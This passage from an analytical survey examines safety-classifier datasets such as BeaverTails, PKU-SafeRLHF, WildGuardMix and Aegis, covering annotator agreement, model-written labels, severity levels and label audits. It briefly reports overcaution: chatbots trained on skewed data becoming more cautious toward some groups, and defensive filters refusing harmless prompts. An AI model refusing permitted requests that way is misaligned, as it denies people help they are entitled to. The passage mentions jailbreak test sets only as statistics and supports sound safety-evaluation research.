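In the harmful cases, the worker had only picked the less bad of two bad answers, which the auditors call an "illusion of choice". Treating "chosen" as "safe" to train a classifier would therefore mislabel more than two answers in five. Most of the correctly labelled answers would be failures by a weak model, of a kind that current chatbots seldom produce.

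The auditors also found that the prompts range from violent crime to what to write with alphabet soup, and the data has no severity labels. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming part, while "American" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. Chatbots trained on the whole dataset could become more overcautious about some groups of people than others. A classifier trained to separate the two parts might also learn to associate words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" with red-teaming.

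Researchers still use the data. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains one chatbot on HH-RLHF and another on a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Separate rankings in BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this mixing in BeaverTails by asking for two rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine should rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. The larger release has 361,903 comparisons for each quality. Safe answers always rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness, so a harmlessness comparison adds information beyond the safety labels only when both answers have the same label.

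Crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, but only 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons and 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so kappa is about 0.22 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.63 for the safety labels.

That limits what any model can learn to predict. Suppose each annotator independently picks the truly more harmful answer with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability

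p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.6091 when p is 0.73. On this assumption, 27% of the individual comparisons are wrong, and even a perfect model would match only 73% of them. A model that the team trained on the smaller release matched 74.37%, so there was probably little left to gain from a better model.

Agreement may be even lower on pairs where both answers are safe or both are unsafe, which is where the comparisons matter most. If a fifth of all pairs had one safe and one unsafe answer, and annotators always agreed on those, they would have agreed on just 51% of the rest. The actual figure for the rest may be higher, because annotators who disagreed about the safety labels would also have disagreed about some of the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

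Crowdworkers do seem to agree more when asked about safety and helpfulness separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also asked them for a single overall preference on the same answers. Agreement was 61.65% for the overall preference, 66.53% for safety and 69.00% for helpfulness. The researchers' agreement with the crowdworkers was at least 90% with separate questions but below 80% with a single overall question. However, agreement on safety was 60.91% in BeaverTails, which asked much the same question, so agreement varies about as much between batches of data as between ways of asking.

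### How much of PKU-SafeRLHF came from models

The Peking University group later built a larger dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025). It has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, about half of them unsafe. Language models wrote most of the prompts and all of the answers, and GPT-4 helped label them.

PKU-SafeRLHF is a harm dataset whose prompts are mostly synthetic. Two models wrote 77.6% of them: Alpaca3-70B, which the team had made from Llama 3, wrote 63.6%, and an uncensored version of WizardLM wrote 14.0%. People could have written at most about 10,000 of the prompts.

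Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe in the *PKU-SafeRLHF* preprint how they selected 30 example prompts for each category of harm and wrote guidelines that a harmful prompt should violate. The models then wrote prompts in sets of three, ranging from minor to severe harm. Alpaca3-70B also gave some of the prompts a backstory. For instance, it added a complaint about the factory's treatment fees to a bare question about secretly dumping industrial wastewater in a river.

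Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generated the answers. For each first answer, the team produced ten alternatives, kept the three least similar to it, removed garbled text and picked one at random for the comparison. Dissimilar answers are easier for annotators to compare, but they give a classifier few training pairs that differ only in one dangerous detail.

The team employed 28 full-time annotators. Earlier annotators had been inconsistent even after long training, so GPT-4 first analysed every question and answer and recommended labels. The annotators saw its analysis and recommendations when they made the final decisions. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, on 20% of the labelled data, and each batch needed a pass rate of at least 80%. Human inspectors and then the researchers checked smaller samples, with a required pass rate of 85%.

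The preprint reports how often the different judges agreed:

| | GPT-4 | Quality control team | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 82.3% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 | | 84.1% | 86.2% |

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which supports using it as an assistant. The crowdworkers' agreement with GPT-4 is harder to interpret because they had seen its recommendations. If they would have agreed with it on 75% of examples when working alone, and switched to its label on 30% of the rest, agreement would rise to 82.5% without the labels necessarily becoming more accurate. A classifier that tends to judge examples as GPT-4 does may therefore have an advantage on these labels, which are best described as human-approved rather than as independent human judgements.

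### Nineteen categories and three levels

As in BeaverTails, a pair is safe only if it is harmless in every category. The 19 categories are national security, insults, discrimination, public health, copyright, violence, drugs, privacy, economic crime, mental manipulation, human trafficking, physical harm, sexual content, cybercrime, public order, environmental damage, psychological harm, white-collar crime and animal abuse. Cybercrime covers computer viruses, which had no category in BeaverTails. Self-harm and child abuse no longer have their own categories, as they did in BeaverTails.

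Each unsafe pair also has a severity level. The last column below shows what share of each level the team's own classifier recognised after training on these labels.

| Level | Typical harm | Share of unsafe pairs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight, and recoverable without outside help | 13.5% | 47% |
| Moderate | Usually illegal, and needs officials or professionals to intervene | 72.5% | 85% |
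| Severe | Affects whole groups, and needs a national or international response | 14% | 64% |

The same classifier was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe pairs, compared with 88% for Llama Guard 2, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data as the test pairs. It was less accurate at predicting the levels, particularly the two rare ones.

The guidelines grade severity largely by how many people could be hurt. Advice to beat up a classmate with an iron rod is minor harm, and harm that kills one person can be moderate. The levels also reflect a particular political view. Private discussion of "reactionary" topics counts as a minor danger to national security, and organising a medium-sized unauthorised protest counts as moderate disorder. An operator elsewhere may not want a classifier to flag either.

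Annotators then compared pairs of answers. For the "dual" preferences they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for the "single" preferences they made one overall choice. The paper reports 166,800 preferences, but PKU-Alignment's page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face lists 83,400 rows in the main file, exactly half as many, presumably because each row holds two judgements.

Under the guidelines, annotators must decide which answer is safer even when both have the same severity, unless the texts are nearly identical. One prompt asks how to hack into a government database. Both answers recommend deceptive emails and have the label "severe", but the annotators judged the first more helpful and the second less harmful.

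### Why comparisons alone give no threshold

Dai and colleagues combine comparisons and safety labels in a cost model, a language model that outputs a single number, the cost, for a question and its answer. A cost above zero means unsafe. For each pair of answers, training reduces the loss

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

Here C is the cost, y_w the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. Each of the other two is small when an answer is on the correct side of zero. (The formula printed in both versions of *PKU-SafeRLHF* leaves out the first term, although the text describes a ranking loss.)

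Take the two answers about the government database, which are both unsafe, so both signs are +1. Three possible cost models put the same distance between them:

| C(y_w) | C(y_l) | Comparison term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 4.36 | 4.49 |

The comparison term is the same in every row because it depends only on the difference. The third model is therefore as good as the first on comparisons alone, but it would pass both answers as safe, a mistake that shows up only in the label terms.

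A single correction to the threshold would not necessarily fix such a model, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same question. The model could add a different constant to the costs for each question without changing any comparison. For example, it might give costs of 3 and 1 to two answers about jaywalking, and costs of −1 and −3 to two answers about bombs. Both pairs would be in the right order, but both jaywalking answers would rank as more dangerous than either bomb answer. The comparisons don't prevent this, although the model probably wouldn't go this wrong in practice because one network scores the answers to every question.

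Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons too. They imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. An unsafe label means that an answer is more harmful than this border answer, and a safe label means that it is less harmful. Because the border is the same for all questions, the labels put all the answers on one scale.

### What comparisons add for a classifier

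*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that this loss forces the model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. That is true, but it need not cause a false alarm, because the two costs can differ without either crossing zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose both answers are safe and the less harmful one has a cost of −3. The loss is then lowest when the other has a cost of −1.5, which is still safe. If both answers are unsafe and the worse one has a cost of 3, the best cost for the milder one is 1.5. The objection is stronger when the comparison is little better than a guess, since the model then has to learn a distinction that may not exist.

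The best evidence for comparisons comes from training chatbots. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca to avoid high-cost answers, using either a cost model trained on rankings and labels or a set of 14 classifiers, one per category in BeaverTails. GPT-4 judged the new answers less harmful than the original Alpaca's 82.57% of the time with the cost model, and 64.50% with the better of two ways of combining the classifiers. Dai and colleagues also got much weaker results when they used a safety classifier's scores as the cost. Comparisons help in training because they show which of two bad answers is less bad, and so which way the chatbot should change.

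A safety classifier instead needs to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and comparing a safe answer with an unsafe one only repeats their labels. The order among unsafe answers is useful to an operator who can do more than block or pass an answer, and who might block the worst ones and send milder ones to a human reviewer. None of these experiments tests whether adding comparisons improves recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so the benefit is unproven for an operator who only blocks or passes answers.

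The accuracy of the cost models doesn't settle it either. In the first of three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues' model put 95.62% of answers on the correct side of zero. In the later rounds, with answers from safer chatbots and new red-team prompts, the figure was about 85%. The first result may also be partly due to how the team split the data. When a question has three answers, each answer appears in two comparisons, so a random split that puts 90% of comparisons in training will usually put a test answer and its label there too. Splitting the data by question avoids this problem too.

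### Reducing the data to safe and unsafe

Many users of this dataset drop the comparisons. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard model on several datasets, including this one, and rewards it for giving the correct verdict and the correct category. AIMS's *PKU-SafeRLHF*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, reduces the data further, to a rating of 0 or 1 for each of 39,994 items.

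This is a reasonable use of the dataset as long as the verdicts come from its safety labels, but deriving them from the comparisons would be a serious mistake. If half of all answers are unsafe and the two labels in a pair are independent, both answers are unsafe in a quarter of pairs and both are safe in another quarter. Calling the less harmful answer "safe" and the other "unsafe" would then mislabel one answer in each of these pairs, or a quarter of all answers. Answers to the same question tend to have the same label, so the true error rate could well be larger.

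Even with correct labels, a binary test doesn't show how severe a classifier's misses are. On a test with the same mix of severity as PKU-SafeRLHF, a classifier that missed every severe answer and caught all other unsafe answers would have a recall of 86%, while one that missed only the minor answers, and all of them, would have a recall of 86.5%.

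## WildGuardMix and Aegis: human labels on mixed sources

People labelled PKU-SafeRLHF with help from GPT-4. In contrast, GPT-4 generated most of the training labels for WildGuardMix, and people labelled only the test split. Later papers often wrongly describe the whole WildGuardMix dataset as human-labelled.

### What went into WildGuardMix

The training split, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items: 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with answers. The counts that Rao and colleagues give for each source add up as follows:

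| Source of the prompts | Items | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, disguised prompts | 40,356 | 47% | Writing instructions and GPT-4 |
| Models, plain prompts | 31,523 | 36% | Writing instructions and GPT-4 |
| Models, examples with tricky answers | 3,501 | 4% | Writing instructions |
| Paid writers | 9,491 | 11% | GPT-4 |
| Real users | 1,888 | 2% | OpenAI's moderation tool |

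Models therefore wrote about 87% of the data. In *GSPR*, Li and colleagues call the 11% "human-LLM interactions", which is easy to mistake for real use. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote nearly all of these prompts, and 6,000 of the 9,491 come from the part of HH-RLHF in which workers asked for ordinary help. Only the 1,888 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat come from people who used a chatbot for their own purposes.

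Most synthetic prompts with answers appear twice, once with a refusal and once with a helpful reply. Rao and colleagues obtained the two answers by adding an instruction to refuse or to comply. A classifier therefore can't predict from the prompt alone whether the answer is a refusal, whereas in BeaverTails it can often predict the label from the question alone. GPT-4 wrote the tricky answers, which include warnings followed by help. An early version of the classifier had often mislabelled this mixture.

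### Who labelled the training data

Each synthetic example started with an intended label. GPT-4 then judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal, and the researchers re-sorted examples where its judgement did not match the intended label. GPT-4 also labelled the paid writers' prompts. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to select 944 harmful and 944 harmless real-user prompts, so the harmful ones lean towards the kinds of harm that the tool detects.

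Human annotators checked only a sample of 500 items, and GPT-4's labels matched their majority vote for 92% of prompts, 82% of answers and 95% of refusal labels.

Only the test split of WildGuardMix has human-annotated labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) nevertheless describes the training split, WildGuardTrain, as a source of "human-annotated labels". *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) attributes the labels in WildGuardMix to trained annotators, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also calls the dataset's original labels human-annotated. The mistake matters most in comparisons of human and synthetic training data, because using WildGuardTrain as the human data means comparing two sets of model labels.

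Cost is a likely reason for using GPT-4 to label the training split. Rao and colleagues paid their annotators $4,305 in total. If that covered the test split, the 500 audited items and about 450 answers to XSTest prompts, they paid $1.61 per item, and labelling the training split at that rate would have cost about $140,000.

### The human-labelled test split

WildGuardTest started as 1,725 prompt-answer pairs, all taken from the synthetic part of the data and labelled by people. The researchers recruited annotators through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Candidates needed an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier work and had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task.

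Three annotators judged each prompt-response pair, answering separate questions about the prompt, the response and whether the response was a refusal. Each question had two possible answers plus "unsure". The majority vote became the label, and the researchers dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen only if one of them chose "unsure". Prompts that split the annotators two to one stayed in the test with the majority's label.

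Fleiss's kappa gives an estimate of the number of such prompts. About 44% of the prompts are harmful, so chance agreement is 0.44² + 0.56² = 0.51, and a kappa of 0.55 means two annotators agreed on 0.51 + 0.55 × 0.49 = 78% of prompts. By the same calculation as for BeaverTails, at least one annotator dissented on about a third of the prompts. The table gives the same estimates for the other questions, ignoring "unsure" votes. Its last column comes from the audit of the training labels.

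| Question | Fleiss's kappa | Split votes | One annotator matches the majority | GPT-4 matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 0.55 | 33% | 89% | 92% |
| Does the answer refuse? | 0.72 | 19% | 94% | 95% |
| Is the answer harmful? | 0.50 | 21% | 93% | 82% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 predicts the majority vote on prompts and refusals about as well as an individual annotator does, even though the annotator's own vote counts towards that majority. It does clearly worse on harmful responses. The audit and the test used different items, which could explain small differences but is unlikely to explain a gap of 11 points. WildGuardTrain's prompt labels are therefore more trustworthy than its response labels.

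After the vote, GPT-4 labelled the test split, and the researchers reread the items where its label differed from the annotators'. This could correct mistakes that only the annotators had made, but not mistakes that also appeared in GPT-4's labels. The check slightly favours GPT-4, which has an F1 of 87.9% on the test's prompts, and WildGuard, the guard model trained on GPT-4's labels, which has 88.9%.

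The paper's 5,299 "human-annotated items" are labels, not texts, so a pair with all three labels counts three times. Li and colleagues used a version of the test with 1,699 labelled prompts, 945 safe and 754 unsafe.

### What each source contributes

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard, leaving out one data source at a time. The scores are F1 percentages. The public test scores are averages over five datasets for prompts, including ToxicChat and the first Aegis dataset, and over four for answers.

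| Training data | Prompts, public tests | Prompts, WildGuardTest | Answers, public tests | Answers, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.1 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Without disguised synthetic prompts | 84.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| Without plain synthetic prompts | 83.6 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 75.5 |
| Without real users' prompts | 83.9 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| Without paid writers' prompts | 84.8 | 86.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |

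The paper's conclusion that every source is essential is too strong. Leaving out the plain synthetic prompts raised the score on WildGuardTest's prompts by 0.9, and leaving out the real users' prompts raised the score on WildGuardTest's answers by 1.1. Differences of this size may be noise.

Removing the 1,888 real-user prompts had a much larger effect on ToxicChat, where WildGuard's F1 fell by 10.3 points, from 70.8 to about 60.5. The average across five tests fell by 2.2 points, or 11 points in total, so nearly all of the loss was on ToxicChat. The labels on the real-user prompts came from a tool that scored only 25.4 on ToxicChat, which suggests that the real users' wording helped more than the accuracy of the labels. Some of the benefit may come from training on prompts similar to those in the test, because LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat both draw on the Vicuna demo.

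Shared sources may also explain the last row. The paid writers' part contains no answers, yet removing it lowered the score on the public tests of answers by 6 points. Two of those four tests, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, use questions from the same Anthropic collections.

### The same prompts with human labels

The ablation changes both the text and the labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison that changed only the labels. They collected new human labels for difficult WildGuardMix prompts and called the resulting dataset AIMS.

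To find difficult prompts, the researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardTrain's English data and ran them on the rest. They kept prompts with an average predicted chance of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, and 70% of those were disguised prompts. Six university students then annotated the prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. After removing nonsensical and unclear prompts, the researchers had 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

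The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These were prompts that classifiers found hard, and the students also disagreed with each other, so the 27.5% is not an estimate of how much of WildGuardTrain is mislabelled. On the 225 prompts that several students labelled, kappa was 0.55. If the students called about half of those prompts harmful, two students would have disagreed on about 22% of them, which is only slightly less often than the students disagreed with the original labels.

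For the comparison, a large model received each prompt with its label and wrote an explanation that led to it. A smaller model then learned to produce the explanation and the label. The researchers kept both models and the training procedure the same and varied only the annotations:

| Annotations on the same prompts | Mean F1 on held-out tests |
|---|---|
| Original WildGuardMix labels | 0.800 |
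| Human labels | 0.811 |
| Human labels and descriptions of intent | 0.822 |

The results favour the human labels, but a gain of 0.011 is uncertain. Ferrao and colleagues give no interval for these three scores. For two other models in the study, the 95% intervals extend about 0.012 either way. The difference between two independent scores with that margin would have a margin of about 0.017. The true margin may be smaller because the models were evaluated on the same tests, but training also adds variation. When the researchers repeated another of their methods with ten sets of generated training data, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.010.

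The full gain of 0.022 is more convincing, but part of it comes from the intent descriptions, which give the smaller model information that a label lacks. A wider comparison of 12 pairs of large and small models adds little support. Training with an intent description, written by a person or a model, gave the best result in nine pairs, but two of the three training options included a description, so chance alone would produce eight on average.

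The study also shows that a modern base model can perform well as a safety classifier without any safety training. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.802 on five tests before such training and 0.808 after training on AIMS. WildGuard, trained on nearly 87,000 items, had 0.804. A starting model this good leaves limited room for better labels on a thousand prompts to improve the average.

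### Errors that agreement does not reveal

An average score can hide which kinds of text a labeller gets wrong. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared model labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments and found that the models wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

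Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. An individual crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. Part of the gap arises because Haiku flags far more comments overall. But when the researchers set all seven language models to flag as many comments as the crowd did, each model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none.

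The error can reverse a finding. People say "you" more often deep in a thread because they are replying to someone. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but by the crowd's labels it falls by 0.12 points. A model can agree better with the crowd overall and still get this trend wrong. When Haiku and Google's Gemma 3 each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd more, with a kappa of 0.31 against Gemma's 0.26. Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed the correct downward trend.

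Yue and Vance did not find this bias in a dataset of chatbot conversations, so there is no reason to assume it affects WildGuardMix. But their point about agreement applies to the audit of its labels. A match on 92% of prompts does not show whether the mismatches are random or concentrated in one kind of prompt. In Ferrao and colleagues' results, the students changed the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the disguised prompts but only 7.0% of the plain ones, which suggests some concentration, at least among hard prompts.

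A common compromise is to have people label only the examples that models disagree about. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes using three models from different companies to relabel examples from nine datasets, including WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. The researchers accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three models agreed and sent the other 12,327 examples to human experts. This cuts the human work by well over half, but no person reviews an error that all three models make, like the one about "you" that the seven models shared.

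### Aegis

People labelled both the training and test data in NVIDIA's Aegis datasets. For the first version, from 2024, NVIDIA took prompts from HH-RLHF and had Mistral-7B answer them. That version's test split, AegisSafetyTest, has 359 prompts.

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger successor, which adds prompts from three other collections: "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks that people had shared online, the questions in Do-Not-Answer, and prompts from a project on AI-assisted red-teaming. Language models helped to write the last two of these collections, and HH-RLHF's writers were paid, so the paper overstates when it says that the potentially harmful prompts come from real-world interactions.

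Of the 34,248 examples, 29,048 have human labels. The other 5,200 are model-written refusals, which count as safe without a human check. The researchers added them because Mistral-7B had complied with so many harmful requests.

Twelve annotators in the United States labelled the examples, with about three annotations for each. Leads rechecked at least 10% to 15% of the work. Agreement was about 74%. If that figure covers the three classes "safe", "unsafe" and "Needs Caution", chance agreement is about 41% and kappa is 0.56. If it covers only safe and unsafe, kappa is about 0.48. Either way, the annotators agreed about as well as those who labelled WildGuardTest.

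Ghosh and colleagues labelled each conversation as a whole, so the label on an unsafe conversation doesn't show whether the prompt, the answer or both are unsafe. They gave the prompt the conversation's label. If a harmless question gets a harmful answer, like the one about buying a tiger, the question is therefore labelled unsafe too. They argue that a prompt that draws out a harmful answer should itself count as unsafe.

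They could not treat answers the same way, because an answer to a harmful prompt may be a refusal. For unsafe conversations, three language models voted on whether the answer was harmful. Using these votes instead of copying the conversation's label to the answer raised the resulting guard model's F1 from 0.51 to 0.76 on WildGuardTest's answers and from 0.52 to 0.88 on answers to XSTest prompts.

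The unsafe response labels in Aegis 2.0 therefore come partly from models. The researchers also chose the three voters and their instructions by how closely the votes matched WildGuard's. WildGuard was trained on GPT-4 output, so GPT-4 indirectly influenced the response labels, even though the team had avoided using its output because of restrictions on commercial use.

NVIDIA's model and WildGuard each did best on prompts from its own dataset:

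| F1 on prompts | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardTest | OpenAI's 2022 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Aegis 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The Aegis model did better on OpenAI's set, but this is weak evidence about the effect of human labels, because the two models also differ in their base model, training prompts and definitions of harm.

### What to do with "Needs Caution"

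Aegis annotators could choose "Needs Caution" when they were unsure whether a text was toxic or when it lacked the context to decide. The majority labels of the 29,048 examples are:

| Majority label | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10,196 | 35% |
| Needs Caution | 3,840 | 13% |
| Unsafe | 15,012 | 52% |

Most classifiers need two classes, so whoever trains one must count the middle label as either safe or unsafe. Counting it as safe gives 14,036 safe and 15,012 unsafe examples and makes the classifier permissive, while counting it as unsafe gives 10,196 safe and 18,852 unsafe examples and makes it defensive. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that dark humour might be acceptable in a chatbot for gamers but not in one for a business.

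The same choice changes the results of a test. Suppose that a classifier flags 90% of the unsafe examples, half of the "Needs Caution" ones and 10% of the safe ones:

| | Needs Caution counts as safe | Needs Caution counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 82% |
| False-positive rate | 21% | 10% |
| Precision | 82% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The classifier flags the same texts in both columns, yet the false-positive rate halves while F1 hardly changes. Two papers can therefore report similar F1 scores for a model on Aegis 2.0 but very different false-positive rates.

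Ghosh and colleagues trained only permissive models on Aegis 2.0. For the first Aegis, NVIDIA released both kinds, each a further-trained Llama Guard, and Rao and colleagues tested them. The table shows F1 on prompts in per cent, with the tests in order of their share of harmful prompts:

| Test | Harmful prompts | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, human-read part | 13% | 70.0 | 73.0 |
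| OpenAI's 2022 set | 31% | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 44% | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 65% | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 77.7 | 70.5 |

The defensive model did better than the permissive one where harmful prompts were more common and worse where they were rarer. This is expected if the models differ mainly in how readily they flag a prompt, since false alarms lower precision most when few prompts are harmful. On HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful and false alarms are therefore impossible, the F1 scores correspond to a recall of 64% for the defensive model and 54% for the permissive one.

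Rao and colleagues also used the two models as filters for a chatbot with weak safeguards. Without a filter, 79.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts succeeded. The permissive filter reduced this to 32.7% and the defensive one to 12.4%, but the defensive filter made the chatbot refuse 16.0% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 3.6% for the permissive one. WildGuard did better than both, allowing 2.4% of the attacks and making the chatbot refuse 0.4% of the harmless prompts, although its training data came from the same process as these prompts.

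### Choosing after training

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, keeps the middle class in its output. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), it labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and one version does so after every token. An operator can count "controversial" as either unsafe or safe, which changes the policy without retraining the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls these options strict mode and loose mode.

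The better mode depends on the test. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version has a higher F1 in strict mode in every language reported, by 13 to 44 points. In another multilingual comparison, in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same version averages 86.8 in loose mode and 79.6 in strict mode. A paper that reports only the better mode for each test overstates the accuracy an operator would get, because an operator has to pick one mode before seeing the labels.

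A language model can also assign the middle label between safe and unsafe. For *DT-Guard* (2026), a model relabelled existing datasets as "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Borderline". A "Borderline" label may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty, whereas "Needs Caution" in Aegis records that human annotators hesitated.

However, "Needs Caution" does not capture disagreement between confident annotators. If two are sure a text is safe and a third is sure it is unsafe, the majority label is "safe". DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that Google researchers published in 2023, keeps every rater's vote. Each conversation has votes from 60 or more people, along with information such as their age and gender, so researchers can also see whether groups of raters disagree.

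The number of votes matters most for contested conversations. If a share p of all possible raters would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters does so with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.4, the chance of an "unsafe" majority is 35%, so the label depends heavily on which raters were asked. With 61 raters, the chance falls to about 6%. The votes also give an estimate of p, so an operator can decide to block anything that a fifth of raters object to, or only what most of them do. However, at 61 votes each, the 86,736 annotations in Aegis 2.0 would cover only about 1,400 conversations, which is enough for a test of contested cases but few for training a guard model.

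## What audits found when they checked the labels

A classifier's test score depends partly on the labels, and since 2023 several research groups have rechecked them. In BeaverTails, one audit changed about 7% of the labels, and another changed about 15% of those it sampled. A checker can reject a label that was not a mistake, so such figures are not necessarily error rates.

### Three reasons to reject a label

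Sometimes the annotator made a mistake. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from BeaverTails in which a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the chatbot replies that there is no legal way to do it. A crowdworker labelled the pair unsafe, although the reply gives no help and the pair is safe under the dataset's own rules.

Other cases are borderline enough that careful annotators can disagree. In one conversation from HarmBench, a user wants to find garages in Los Angeles that strip stolen cars, and the chatbot suggests contacting the police and asking at scrapyards. HarmBench's label was "safe", but auditors changed it to "unsafe" for *CourtGuard*, a paper about a system in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a written policy. The original label seems at least as good as the new one.

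A label can also be correct but incomplete, because many datasets record only the most obvious category of harm for each text. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ten experts mark every category that applied to each of 15,063 texts. By majority vote, the experts assigned 24,034 categories, about 1.6 per text. If a classifier named all of them and the test accepted only one per text, 37% of its correct answers would count as wrong.

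When auditors disagree with a label, the remedy depends on the reason. Mistakes need correcting and borderline cases need votes from more annotators, but if the original annotators were answering a different question from the auditors, the label may be best left alone.

### Labels that contradict their neighbours

Zhu and colleagues wanted to find wrong labels without paying people to reread everything. Their method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours share the same true label. Differences between neighbours' labels must then come from labelling errors. If annotators mislabel a share e of texts at random, two neighbours have different labels with probability

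2e(1 − e)

so counting the mismatches gives an estimate of e. The full method compares labels in groups of three, which lets it estimate separate error rates for safe and unsafe texts. It then changes the labels that their neighbours contradict most strongly.

| Dataset | What the original label recorded | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | Whether the answer is safe | 4.46% |
| BeaverTails | Whether the answer is safe | 6.96% |
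| Anthropic's red-team conversations | How well the red-teamer thought the attack had worked | 12.36% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | Which of two answers is less harmful | 15.11% |

The two highest figures are for datasets whose labels never recorded whether a text was safe. To turn the comparisons into labels, Zhu and colleagues marked the less harmful conversation in each pair "harmless" and the other "harmful", which mislabels one of them whenever both are harmful. They estimated with their method that the resulting labels were no better than chance. BERT, a small language model from 2018, matched only 49.7% of them after training. The researchers attribute this to splitting the pairs.

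Each label in the red-team data is the red-teamer's own rating on a five-level scale, and Ganguli and colleagues describe these ratings as subjective and noisy. Zhu and colleagues counted the bottom two levels as harmless, split long conversations into single exchanges, and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. One of the "errors" they found is an exchange where the user wants help with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help. Its "harmful" label presumably reflects what came later in the conversation.

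The 7% figure for BeaverTails may mostly reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhu and colleagues count more than 300,000 conversations in the dataset, but that is the number of labels, not distinct texts. Unless they removed the duplicates, a pair's nearest neighbours were often the same pair labelled by other crowdworkers, and the method was mostly finding minority votes. With three labels per pair, the crowdworkers' agreement rate implies that about 9% of labels are minority votes, so a figure of 7% is unsurprising. That 7% would include both mistakes and borderline cases.

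People checked the method only on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. They reread 1,000 comments whose toxicity label the method had flagged as wrong and 1,000 that it had not flagged:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People rejected the original label | 415 | 189 |
| People kept the original label | 585 | 811 |

The method found wrong labels more often than random picking would have, but these readers preferred the original label in most flagged cases. They were especially doubtful of proposed changes from "non-toxic" to "toxic", agreeing with only 342 of 903.

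The second column is more troubling because the readers' rejection rates imply that about 20% of all the toxicity labels are wrong, four times the 4.82% that the method changed. Part of the difference may be due to different standards. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of its original raters had called it toxic, so a reader who sided with the majority would reject some of those labels.

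### When the checker applies another policy

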